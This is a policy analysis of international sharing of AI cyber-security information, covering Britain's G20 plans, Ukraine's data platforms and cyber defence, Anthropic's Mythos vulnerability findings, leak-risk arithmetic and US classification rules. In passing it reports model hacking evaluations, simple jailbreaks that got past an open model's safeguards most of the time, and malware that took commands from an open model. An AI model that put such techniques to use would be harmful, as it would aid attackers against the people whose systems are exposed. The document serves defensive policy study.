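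Burnham's main concern is that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. China has as much reason as Britain to fear a system that nobody controls, so it makes sense to include China in that discussion. A group that includes China could not be trusted with details of unpatched flaws, but members of the compact could still agree to share useful, less sensitive information, such as prompt incident reports and the findings of independent experts.

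*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a Chatham House assessment from December, concludes that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Since the G20 works by consensus, either could block the compact. Washington and Beijing said in May that they would reopen official talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. But Tanner and colleagues recount that at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, the United States took part only at working level and stressed adoption and economic growth. Later that month China launched its own AI cooperation organisation with 29 founding members.

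Time is another difficulty. Britain is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Anthropic's forecast in June was right, many other developers will have models comparable to Mythos Preview at least five months before then. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

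Britain has not settled its own rules either. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Burnham has since said that international principles should come before a dedicated AI law, for which there is no timetable. Britain is therefore asking other governments to endorse independent checks on developers that its own law does not require.

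### What they can share without frontier access

Without early access to American models, middle powers can still learn a good deal about current attacks and the models most criminals can get, but much less about what an unreleased model will make possible.

Evidence of misuse is probably the most useful thing these countries have to share. In late November attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. A French or Japanese ministry could search its own networks for the same traces without knowing which model was involved. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would produce more of this evidence by requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, though the government has promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. The developer may be able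 to fill gaps in victims' evidence if the attackers used a hosted model, but perhaps nobody can if they ran an open one.

Middle powers can also test open models without anyone's permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. Defenders would learn from these tests what a criminal can run at home today. Ten institutes could divide the work, each testing a different model or danger, and the better-funded ones could lend computing power to the rest. The institutes could also use the models to look for flaws in software that their countries' hospitals share. But the most dangerous models may not be available to test this way. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to release the weights of those models.

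Governments could refuse to buy a model unless its developer shared test results and warned them of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic has already promised Washington such warnings, so extending them to a large group of buyers should take little extra effort. Brookings recommends binding agreements on joint public purchasing, mainly to support middle-power industry, but governments could use the same method to obtain test results and warnings. But a purchase contract would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey its own government. To prepare for such a shutdown, buyers would need a fallback, and Brookings suggests stocks of advanced chips and open models they can run themselves.

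The AI Office's legal powers could fill part of the remaining gap, since a developer can refuse a customer's request but not a lawful demand. If the office used those powers to obtain incident reports and test results on the strongest models sold in Europe, the EU would have information that even the US government, whose framework is voluntary, might want.

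## Ukraine as a partner

Ukraine builds no frontier models, so it has no early access or test results to trade. It can offer evidence of cyberattacks, because Russian state hackers have been trying out their methods on Ukrainian networks since 2014. That year, according to the German Marshall Fund (2023), they attacked the Central Electoral Commission's computers to make a far-right candidate appear to have won the presidency. Russian media exposed the attack by broadcasting the false result early, and CERT-UA stopped it.

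Later attacks targeted infrastructure. *Cyber Security—Partnership between Defence, Society and Private Companies*, a study for the Australian Army by Warren, Bartley and colleagues, lists attacks on regional power grids in 2015 and on Kyiv's electricity transmission system in 2016, followed by the destructive NotPetya malware in 2017. It reports 3,000 attacks on Ukrainian critical infrastructure in 2023.

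The NotPetya cyberattack is the best argument for getting early warnings from Ukraine. The malware entered computer networks through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread within hours to companies abroad, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. A technical warning in the first hour might have given some of those companies time to disconnect.

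Ukraine has also had early experience of attacks that use AI. In July 2025 CERT-UA described LAMEHUG, a malicious program that sent written instructions to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open Chinese model, and received commands for searching an infected computer and copying its files. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. Samples like this show testing institutes how attackers use AI in practice, which they can't learn from benchmarks of what a model could do for an attacker.

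Many of the attacks on Ukraine are cruder. Warren and colleagues quote a journalist who called Russia's wartime operations relentless but relatively simple sabotage, and they conclude that the attacks have done no significant damage to Ukraine's command structure or critical infrastructure. Their research ended in December 2024, so it does not cover attacks that use current AI models. But a Polish hospital is more likely to suffer a simple attack than a sophisticated one, and Ukrainian defenders know which precautions hold up under constant attack.

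### Battlefield data that stays in Ukraine

Ukraine has military data that its allies want, and it has found a way to let them use the data without handing it over. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The defence ministry's platform for this, Avengers Labs, holds about 5 million frames labelled to show tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle.

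Partners can train models on the footage but never receive it. *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, explains that developers submit the code for training their model and checking its accuracy. The training then runs on the ministry's platform, and the developers cannot copy or extract the images. A ministry official told the outlet that the platform follows NIST's security guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

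A weakness of this design is that a trained model can retain traces of its training images, and a drone maker presumably has to take the finished model away. Someone who stole the model might recover some of the data, though far less than by stealing the footage itself.

*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, summarises the main conditions for joining, set out in a cabinet resolution of March 2026. A company must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be under no sanctions and stay out of occupied territory. Companies from partner countries can also apply.

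People in the industry disagree about how much the data is worth. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* draws on a Kyiv outlet's interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders. They commonly complained that battlefield footage varies widely in quality, and one developer called labelling and cleaning it the most expensive part of the work. The ministry points to a system trained on the data that it says detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, but it gives no false-alarm rate, which makes the figure hard to judge.

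The platform matters to an agreement on AI and cyber security because it gives Kyiv something to bargain with and is a working example of a government letting others use secret data without handing it over. Its pictures of tanks would not help CAISI measure a model's hacking skills or help a bank spot an intruder.

### The agreements with Germany and Britain

In April 2026 Fedorov and his German counterpart, Boris Pistorius, signed a memorandum that gives German partners access to combat data from DELTA and other systems to train AI models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange* adds that the two countries will analyse how German weapons, including the PzH 2000 howitzer and the IRIS-T air defence system, perform in combat. In the wider *Declaration on a strategic partnership between Germany and Ukraine* (Bundesregierung, 2026),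 the governments also promised to cooperate on "sovereign AI", including European models and AI for languages other than English.

Britain followed on 24 August, when Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a declaration in Kyiv. The British government called Britain the first international partner to gain access to Avengers Labs, although the Ukrainian government had already called the German memorandum a first. The difference, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), is that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had not let a foreign country use the infrastructure on which it trains its own models.

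The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* covers work between governments, companies and universities on jointly developed models, cyber security and ways of checking that AI systems are reliable. Each country keeps control of its own data, and they can pass the results to trusted allies only if both agree, much as under originator control. The declaration is not legally binding, does not mention frontier models, and does not offer Ukraine any of AISI's test results.

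In return for the data, Britain offers help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). One pilot project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at a defence site. British officials say the technology could later protect railways and energy infrastructure, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially drones that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail.

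Britain's gain from these first projects is easier to see than Ukraine's. The two governments planned further arrangements within a few months of the signing, and could use them to have AISI help Ukraine test models.

### No known access to Mythos

No public record shows that any Ukrainian body has access to a Mythos model. *Another 150 organizations from 15 countries will gain access to Anthropic's Mythos*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, named no Ukrainian participant in the June expansion of Project Glasswing and no Ukrainian recipient of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *A Roundup of Artificial Intelligence Developments in April 2026* (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos but did not mention any access by the council. A secret arrangement is possible, since a country at war has good reason not to publicise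 its defences.

Ukraine benefits indirectly from its American suppliers' access to Mythos. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations in late 2025. Its paper *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026) reports that over 85% of the organisations relied heavily on American suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. All four were launch partners in Project Glasswing. When they use Mythos to find and fix a flaw in their products, their Ukrainian customers get the fix too.

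Nobody abroad is known to be using such a model on software that Ukrainians wrote for their own use, the kind of program through which NotPetya arrived. Ukraine's most pressing need is probably a way to scan and repair this code. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. CERT-UA or a Ukrainian grid operator could plausibly qualify if Anthropic was willing and Washington did not object.

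Relying on such a model would also be risky. After the June shutdown, the Ukrainian legal scholar Oleksii Kostenko warned that a foreign government could cut critical infrastructure off from AI with a single decision, a "strategic vulnerability" for a country at war. ZN.ua's *Відключення нових моделей Claude показало два ризики для України* reports that he wants Ukraine to pass its own AI law and build its own language model. A national model is unlikely to match Mythos at finding flaws, but it could keep public services running if foreign models became unavailable.

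### The channels into Kyiv

Foreign governments coordinate much of their civilian cyber aid to Ukraine through the Tallinn Mechanism, which Ukraine and ten other countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Poland, set up in December 2023. Ukrainian agencies list what they need, and donors match the requests with money, equipment and training to avoid duplication. The donors had raised about €200 million by the end of 2024. In April 2026 Germany promised to strengthen its cyber support through the mechanism, partly to help Ukraine prepare for EU membership. The mechanism has no known role in sharing AI test results or information about unpatched flaws.

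In November 2023 ENISA and Ukraine's cyber security agencies signed a working arrangement on training, good practice and exchanging information about threats. That year Ukraine also joined NATO's cyber centre, the CCDCOE, as a contributing participant, a status open to countries outside NATO. It has also begun joining the EU Cyber Reserve, a pool of private specialists that ENISA manages and governments can call in when an attack overwhelms their own staff.

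A British-funded project gave Ukraine's State Cyber Protection Centre and CERT-UA access to Google Threat Intelligence and two similar commercial services, which analysts can use to link the servers behind an attack. Microsoft set up an encrypted, round-the-clock channel with the Ukrainian government. According to Warren and colleagues, the company also supplied a patch against a new kind of malicious code aimed at Ukrainian military and government bodies. Ukraine depends on agreements with individual governments for secret intelligence. Yehor Chernev, a member of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, said in a statement published by the parliament that Britain's security agreement with Ukraine includes intelligence assistance until Ukraine joins NATO.

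Ukraine's own law, however, has not kept up with practice. The CCDCOE found that the main cyber security law and strategy lack the detailed regulations needed to carry them out. Until 2025 the law on public-private partnerships did not list cyber security as a field it covered, which in effect blocked formal contracts between the state and companies that defend networks. Parliament has since added it, but the law still suits long building projects better than emergency work during an attack. A separate bill on cooperation in cyber security reached parliament in October 2025. Volunteers and private firms that respond to attacks mostly work without clear legal status.

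People have worked around these gaps by relying on personal trust. Respondents told the centre that they coordinated mainly over Signal, WhatsApp and direct contact, which was often faster than official channels. The centre acknowledges that its sample was small, but the finding matters to any government considering sharing secrets with Kyiv. The sender of an informal message can't easily tell who else has seen it, and the arrangement may break down when one of the two people changes jobs. Respondents wanted a formal system for rapid exchange, which a foreign partner would need too.

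### The American pause of March 2025

On 5 March 2025, five days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House, the CIA director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Washington had already suspended military aid. It restored both on 11 March, when Ukrainian negotiators meeting the Americans in Saudi Arabia accepted a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

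The pause in intelligence sharing lasted about a week. The satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users' access to images supplied through an American government programme, and Ukrainian soldiers reportedly had less help in aiming American rockets. Russian troops advanced quickly in the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine then held, and retook Sudzha, the main town there, at about the time the intelligence resumed. Ukrainian supply lines in Kursk were failing before the pause, so it is hard to say how much ground Ukraine lost because of it. It is also unclear whether warnings about cyberattacks stopped.

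France said that it was still sharing its own intelligence. But European governments could not fill the gap by passing on American material they held, because originator control let Washington veto its release. Companies can also withhold help. The CCDCOE reports that Elon Musk declined to switch on his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet. If Ukraine depended on an American model or American warnings, it would have reason to want a second source, or at least advance notice of any cutoff.

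### The argument over admission

The clearest lesson drawn from Ukraine's practice is to decide who gets access under published criteria. *What Ukraine's Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, cites TrophyLab, a Ukrainian platform for studying captured Russian weapons. TrophyLab offers schematics, known weaknesses and physical samples to allied armed forces, intelligence services and hundreds of companies. Ukraine vets these users, and can remove them, under published criteria. The institute contrasts this with the June executive order, which leaves "trusted partners" undefined. It argues that tools and threat intelligence do more good when they reach many defenders under a known rule, particularly the smaller institutions that most need help.

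R Street writes about American policy and does not call for admitting Ukraine to anything. The comparison is also limited because TrophyLab shares the weaknesses of Russian weapons. If a list of those leaked, Russia might repair the weapons and Ukraine would lose an advantage, but a leaked list of unpatched Windows flaws would expose Ukraine and all its allies to attack. Ukraine's example therefore supports widely sharing evidence about attackers more than widely sharing defenders' own flaws. The case for published criteria still holds, because Washington could publish its conditions for receiving a secret without revealing the secret.

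Supporters of admission can also argue that Ukraine often encounters new Russian hacking methods first. But CERT-UA already publishes many of its warnings, so allies get some of that benefit without admitting Ukraine. Admission would have to give them more, such as the malicious files, details too sensitive to publish, or direct warnings within the hour.

The most serious objection to sharing with Ukraine is that Russia has agents in Ukrainian institutions. In July 2022 Zelensky removed the head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), citing more than 650 treason and collaboration cases involving law enforcement staff. In February 2025 the SBU arrested a senior officer of its counterterrorism centre on suspicion of spying for Russia. According to the SBU, Russian hackers had also been in the systems of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, for months before they disabled its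 service in December 2023.

These cases show that Ukraine hunts for spies and has many to find. Its potential partners have had similar failures. German police arrested an officer of Germany's foreign intelligence service in 2022 for passing secrets to Russia, and in 2023 an American airman was caught posting classified documents online, some about Ukraine's air defences. Still, Russia tries harder to penetrate Ukraine's government than almost any other. A partner would be wise to assume that some of what it sends will reach Russia, and to weigh that loss against the benefit to defenders.

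Russian troops can also capture equipment, as they did when they occupied Kherson in 2022 and seized data centres and network hardware. Ukraine has reduced this danger by moving government data to the cloud, some of it to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Using a frontier model only over the internet would reduce the danger further, because captured computers would contain no model weights and the developer could cancel the account. Soldiers could still find reports and messages saved on a laptop or phone.

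A third worry is that Ukraine would use what it receives to attack. The IT Army, a volunteer force that the government created after the 2022 invasion, has attacked Russian websites and infrastructure, and its legal status remains unclear. A government fighting for survival would be tempted to use an unpatched flaw against a Russian railway before reporting it. The United States and Britain also use flaws for espionage, so they can hardly object in principle, but they may not want an American model to contribute to a Ukrainian attack that Russia might respond to. Products that return only a finished patch would reduce the temptation but not remove it, because a skilled engineer can often work out the original flaw from the patch.

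Ukraine belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so it lacks some of the security rules and legal duties that members share. But Anthropic did not make membership a condition for Project Glasswing, whose reported newcomers included organisations from Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea. Allies have also trusted Ukraine with particular secrets even though it is not a member. In August Britain agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information on the British components of the SCALP long-range missile. In a joint innovation programme, UNITE – Brave NATO, the alliance and Ukraine evaluate proposals together and each pays for its own side's companies (NATO, 2026).

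The CCDCOE offers a more direct precedent, since Ukraine takes part there without being a member of NATO. An AI agreement could give Ukraine a similarly limited role. CERT-UA would supply attack samples and promptly receive warnings and patches, but it would not have access to live lists of unpatched flaws. Ukraine could also reasonably ask for help scanning its own software, since a leak of the findings would mainly endanger Ukraine itself.

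## Does wider sharing help defenders more than attackers?

Keeping Ukraine, or any other country, off the live list of unpatched flaws makes sense only if the danger of a leak outweighs the good its engineers could do with the list. Before users are safe from a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, the maintainer has to write a patch, and every hospital and bank that runs the software has to install it. Telling more people can speed up each step, but it also gives attackers more places to steal the details from.

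Whether wider sharing helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on who receives the information. Defenders benefit when it reaches a product's maintainer, who can repair the flaw. Telling more governments about a flaw in someone else's product does not in itself produce a patch, because they can only take vulnerable machines off the internet, monitor them more closely, or lend the maintainer engineers.

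### What attackers gain from a model like Mythos

The AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, it completed 22 steps on average and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts. No model had finished the attack before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might have got further.

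Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. In May a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, Shah reported.

Neither network had anyone defending it, as in the later test of Kimi K3, so the institute could not say how Mythos Preview would perform against well-defended systems. Like the Five Eyes agencies, the institute gave organisations basic advice, which a hospital can follow without access to secret information.

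The autumn's attacks fit that advice. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. It would be most likely to miss quiet intrusions through unknown flaws, so its sample probably overrepresents crude attacks.

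Defenders were short of people as well as information. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. Such teams need to know which of the published flaws to fix first. Governments can share a priority list widely at little risk, because attackers can already read about the same flaws.

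### Finding is fast and fixing is slow

The evidence on unpatched flaws comes mainly from Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older AI model. These organisations own the code they scanned, so the people who learned of a flaw could fix it themselves.

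Patching went more slowly for open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model tended to overrate severity. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covered only the quick repairs, since the project had started so recently.

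The backlog has grown since. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the dashboard's count of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, to 4,458. If maintainers kept patching at the average rate of those five months, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. That projection is rough, since some reports are false alarms and some patches go unannounced.

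Critics read the figures more harshly. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and compares them with all 37,966 candidate flaws the models had produced. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the candidates by November.

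VulnCheck's more damaging finding is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it linked to Anthropic. Early repair may have kept attackers away from the rest, or most may never have been much use to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's advertised accuracy of 94.2% covers findings that outside firms reviewed, but the company also sends maintainers unreviewed reports if they ask for them.

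A government that passed all this on to its allies would be sending them a great deal of work, some of it worthless, but it could also ask them to help. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and more than 31,000 candidates were still waiting for outside review in November. British, Japanese or Ukrainian engineers could check some of them and help write patches for the projects their own countries rely on.

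### The cost of a longer list

The illustrative leak calculation for a small circle also applies to a single finding. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding before the maintainer patches the flaw. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five recipients, 14% with 15 (the number of countries on the reported list of Glasswing newcomers), and 27.5% with 32 (the membership of NATO).

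The risk of a leak depends as much on how long recipients must keep the secret as on how many of them there are. Anthropic's disclosure policy follows the industry convention of allowing 90 days for a fix. If each recipient's 1% chance of leaking covers those 90 days, and a leak is equally likely on any of them, then 32 recipients who must keep a secret for two weeks run a risk of about 5%, the same as five recipients who must keep it for 90 days. Telling 32 governments rather than five would therefore not increase the risk of a leak if it made the repair more than six times faster. Governments that only receive a warning probably wouldn't speed up the repair that much. It is more plausible if they send engineers to help a project run by a single volunteer.

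In practice, some recipients are more careful than others. If 31 of them each had a 0.1% chance of leaking and a 32nd had a 10% chance, the total risk would be about 13%, and leaving out the careless one would cut it to 3%. An alliance would gain more from checking each member's security than from limiting its size. Ukraine might well score worse than average on such a check because Russian spies target it heavily.

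Breaches are also not independent. Several governments may use the same email provider or contractor, so one break-in exposes them all. If each government's individual risk is held fixed, this lowers the chance of any leak, because breaches tend to happen together. But a thief who gets into a shared system may take every finding stored there, and the calculation covers the loss of only one.

Dividing the list among countries would limit that damage. A single breach could expose more than 31,000 unreviewed candidates if all 15 countries held the full list, but about 2,100 if each country checked a different fifteenth. The chance of at least one leak would still be 14%, but the expected number of leaked candidates would be no higher than if a single country held them all.

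The calculation also leaves out the risk of telling nobody. An attacker may find the flaw independently while the few people who know about it wait for a patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's duplicates, more than 1,600 by November, as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. They therefore don't show that others found the flaws first, although VulnCheck suggested they did. VulnCheck gave better evidence in an earlier analysis of the ledger. It noted several flaws that maintainers seem to have patched before Anthropic reported them. It also cited a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. AISLE was on the defenders' side, but an attacker could have found the same flaw.

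### How long a secret stays useful

Independent discovery becomes more likely as other models catch up. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The institute compared models on 70 short tasks and on its simulated networks, and the gap was narrower on the short tasks. It said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of them.

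A head start of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April would end between August and November. Anthropic's researchers said in September that it was over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in stressing the danger. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is a little less alarming, because counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

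AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open Chinese model, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

Restricting Mythos gave defenders several months, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was premature when it argued in June that progress in open models made it pointless to argue over who could use Mythos. But during those months maintainers fixed only a small part of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anyone using an open model still has to look at the right code to find a particular flaw, so many of the unpatched flaws may stay hidden for longer, though this is not a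 reliable protection for software that thousands of attackers have reason to examine.

Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and open-source projects often publish fixes in their code some time before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of that delay in Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

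Once a fix is public, keeping the flaw secret no longer protects organisations that have not installed it. A Polish hospital that takes three weeks to test an update is exposed for most of that time, no matter how few governments knew of the flaw beforehand. Its national cyber agency could help by telling staff a few days ahead to be ready to install a serious update. The warning would need to name the product but not the flaw, so a leak would give attackers little to work with. It could therefore be shared with many more countries than details of the flaw could.

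### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that the June executive order assigned to the Treasury would collect reports of software flaws from many finders, merge duplicates and pass each flaw to the people who can fix it. Duplicate reports are already a problem. Anthropic alone filed so many that it had to lower its published totals in November, and other companies and agencies are scanning much of the same software. Without a central record, a maintainer could get reports of the same flaw from five governments.

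The order does not mention allied governments, so a British or Ukrainian agency would need a separate arrangement with the Treasury. The G7's cyber expert group is one possible route, but its members work in finance, so it would be an indirect way to warn a Ukrainian power company.

A clearinghouse that dealt only with Americans could not do its job, however, because many of the people who repair widely used software live elsewhere. Stenberg, for instance, maintains curl from Sweden, so the Treasury would have to send a report about a curl flaw abroad to get it fixed, whether or not it shared reports with the Swedish government. The Treasury could give full details to the maintainer of the affected software, wherever that person lives, and give allied governments only the product's name and the date of the fix.

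An agency in France or Japan that reported an unpatched flaw to Washington would want assurance that the NSA would not use it for spying before the maintainer fixed it. A rule that every report goes to the maintainer within a few days would ease that worry and keep reports from piling up at the desk. American officials may resist it because it would limit their freedom to hold flaws back.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

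In early December the question of whom to tell arose over flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, bank transfers and software updates, which is much harder to repair than a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

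The companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The pace of open models supports this. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December. That figure measures general ability rather than skill at cryptography,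 and the gap would be longer if it counted the companies' unreleased models. Even so, a pause at two American companies would not stop researchers in Beijing from pursuing the same research with their own models.

The NSA has more reason to be cautious about a cryptographic weakness than about a flaw in one program. A maintainer can patch a browser in days, but a cryptographic method may be built into millions of devices, and replacing it can take years. A leak in the meantime would do far more damage, which is a reason to tell very few people at first. But the agency also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that stayed secret, and allies have to allow for that when it asks them not to disclose one.

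It is unclear whether the companies or the American government told any allied government before the news broke. Allies would need early warning because the repair takes so long. Once a government knows which method is in doubt, it can start listing where its ministries, banks and armed forces use it and planning the replacement, even without knowing how the weakness works. Washington could give that limited warning within days to the agencies that already protect secret communications, such as Britain's GCHQ, and to a wider group once a replacement was ready. Governments left out of the first group would also want to know when they would be told, because messages that a rival intercepts today may still be sensitive when someone learns to read them.

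## Law, secrecy and company contracts

An American official would have to approve release to a foreign government before GCHQ could receive even a limited warning about a cryptographic method. Other rules apply to information the companies hold. Some of these rules are laws, while others are instructions or contract terms that officials and companies could change themselves.

### Classification and release to foreigners

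American officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. They can classify the NSA's knowledge of flaws in its own networks, intelligence on a Russian hacking group, or the results of a test that CAISI runs in a classified setting. They ordinarily can't classify a browser flaw that Anthropic found with its own model, so the company can report it to the browser's maker in any country unless another rule forbids it.

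The June executive order made more test results classified. It requires agencies to share results from its secret benchmark with the developer only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers may learn little about how officials assess their models. OpenAI might therefore know that a model counts as "covered" but not which tasks the model completed, so it could not share those details with AISI.

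American material marked NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", cannot be shared with even a fully cleared British official. Other documents list the countries that may see them. If someone marks a test report NOFORN out of habit, AISI cannot read it until that decision is reviewed.

Such reviews slow exchanges even with Britain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed about 40 people in the United States and Britain for a 2022 study with RUSI. CSIS's *The Case for Cooperation* traces the problem to American disclosure rules issued in 2013, which largely repeat guidance from 1998 and do not distinguish the Five Eyes partners from other states. Individual agencies have found ways to speed up sharing, but CSIS concluded that officials who want to share still face legal and technical obstacles.

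Officials usually share classified findings through a "tearline", a less sensitive summary written for a wider audience. Suppose the NSA tested a model on a copy of a Pentagon network. The full report would describe the network, but the tearline could name only the commercial product that let the model in and the setting that would have stopped it, which is all a hospital would need. But officials have to write each summary by hand, and CSIS judged in 2022 that the method could not keep up with the volume of data. It is less likely to keep up now that a single model can produce thousands of findings. CSIS recommended letting trained junior staff release specified kinds of information to certain partners, and exploring whether AI could draft the summaries.

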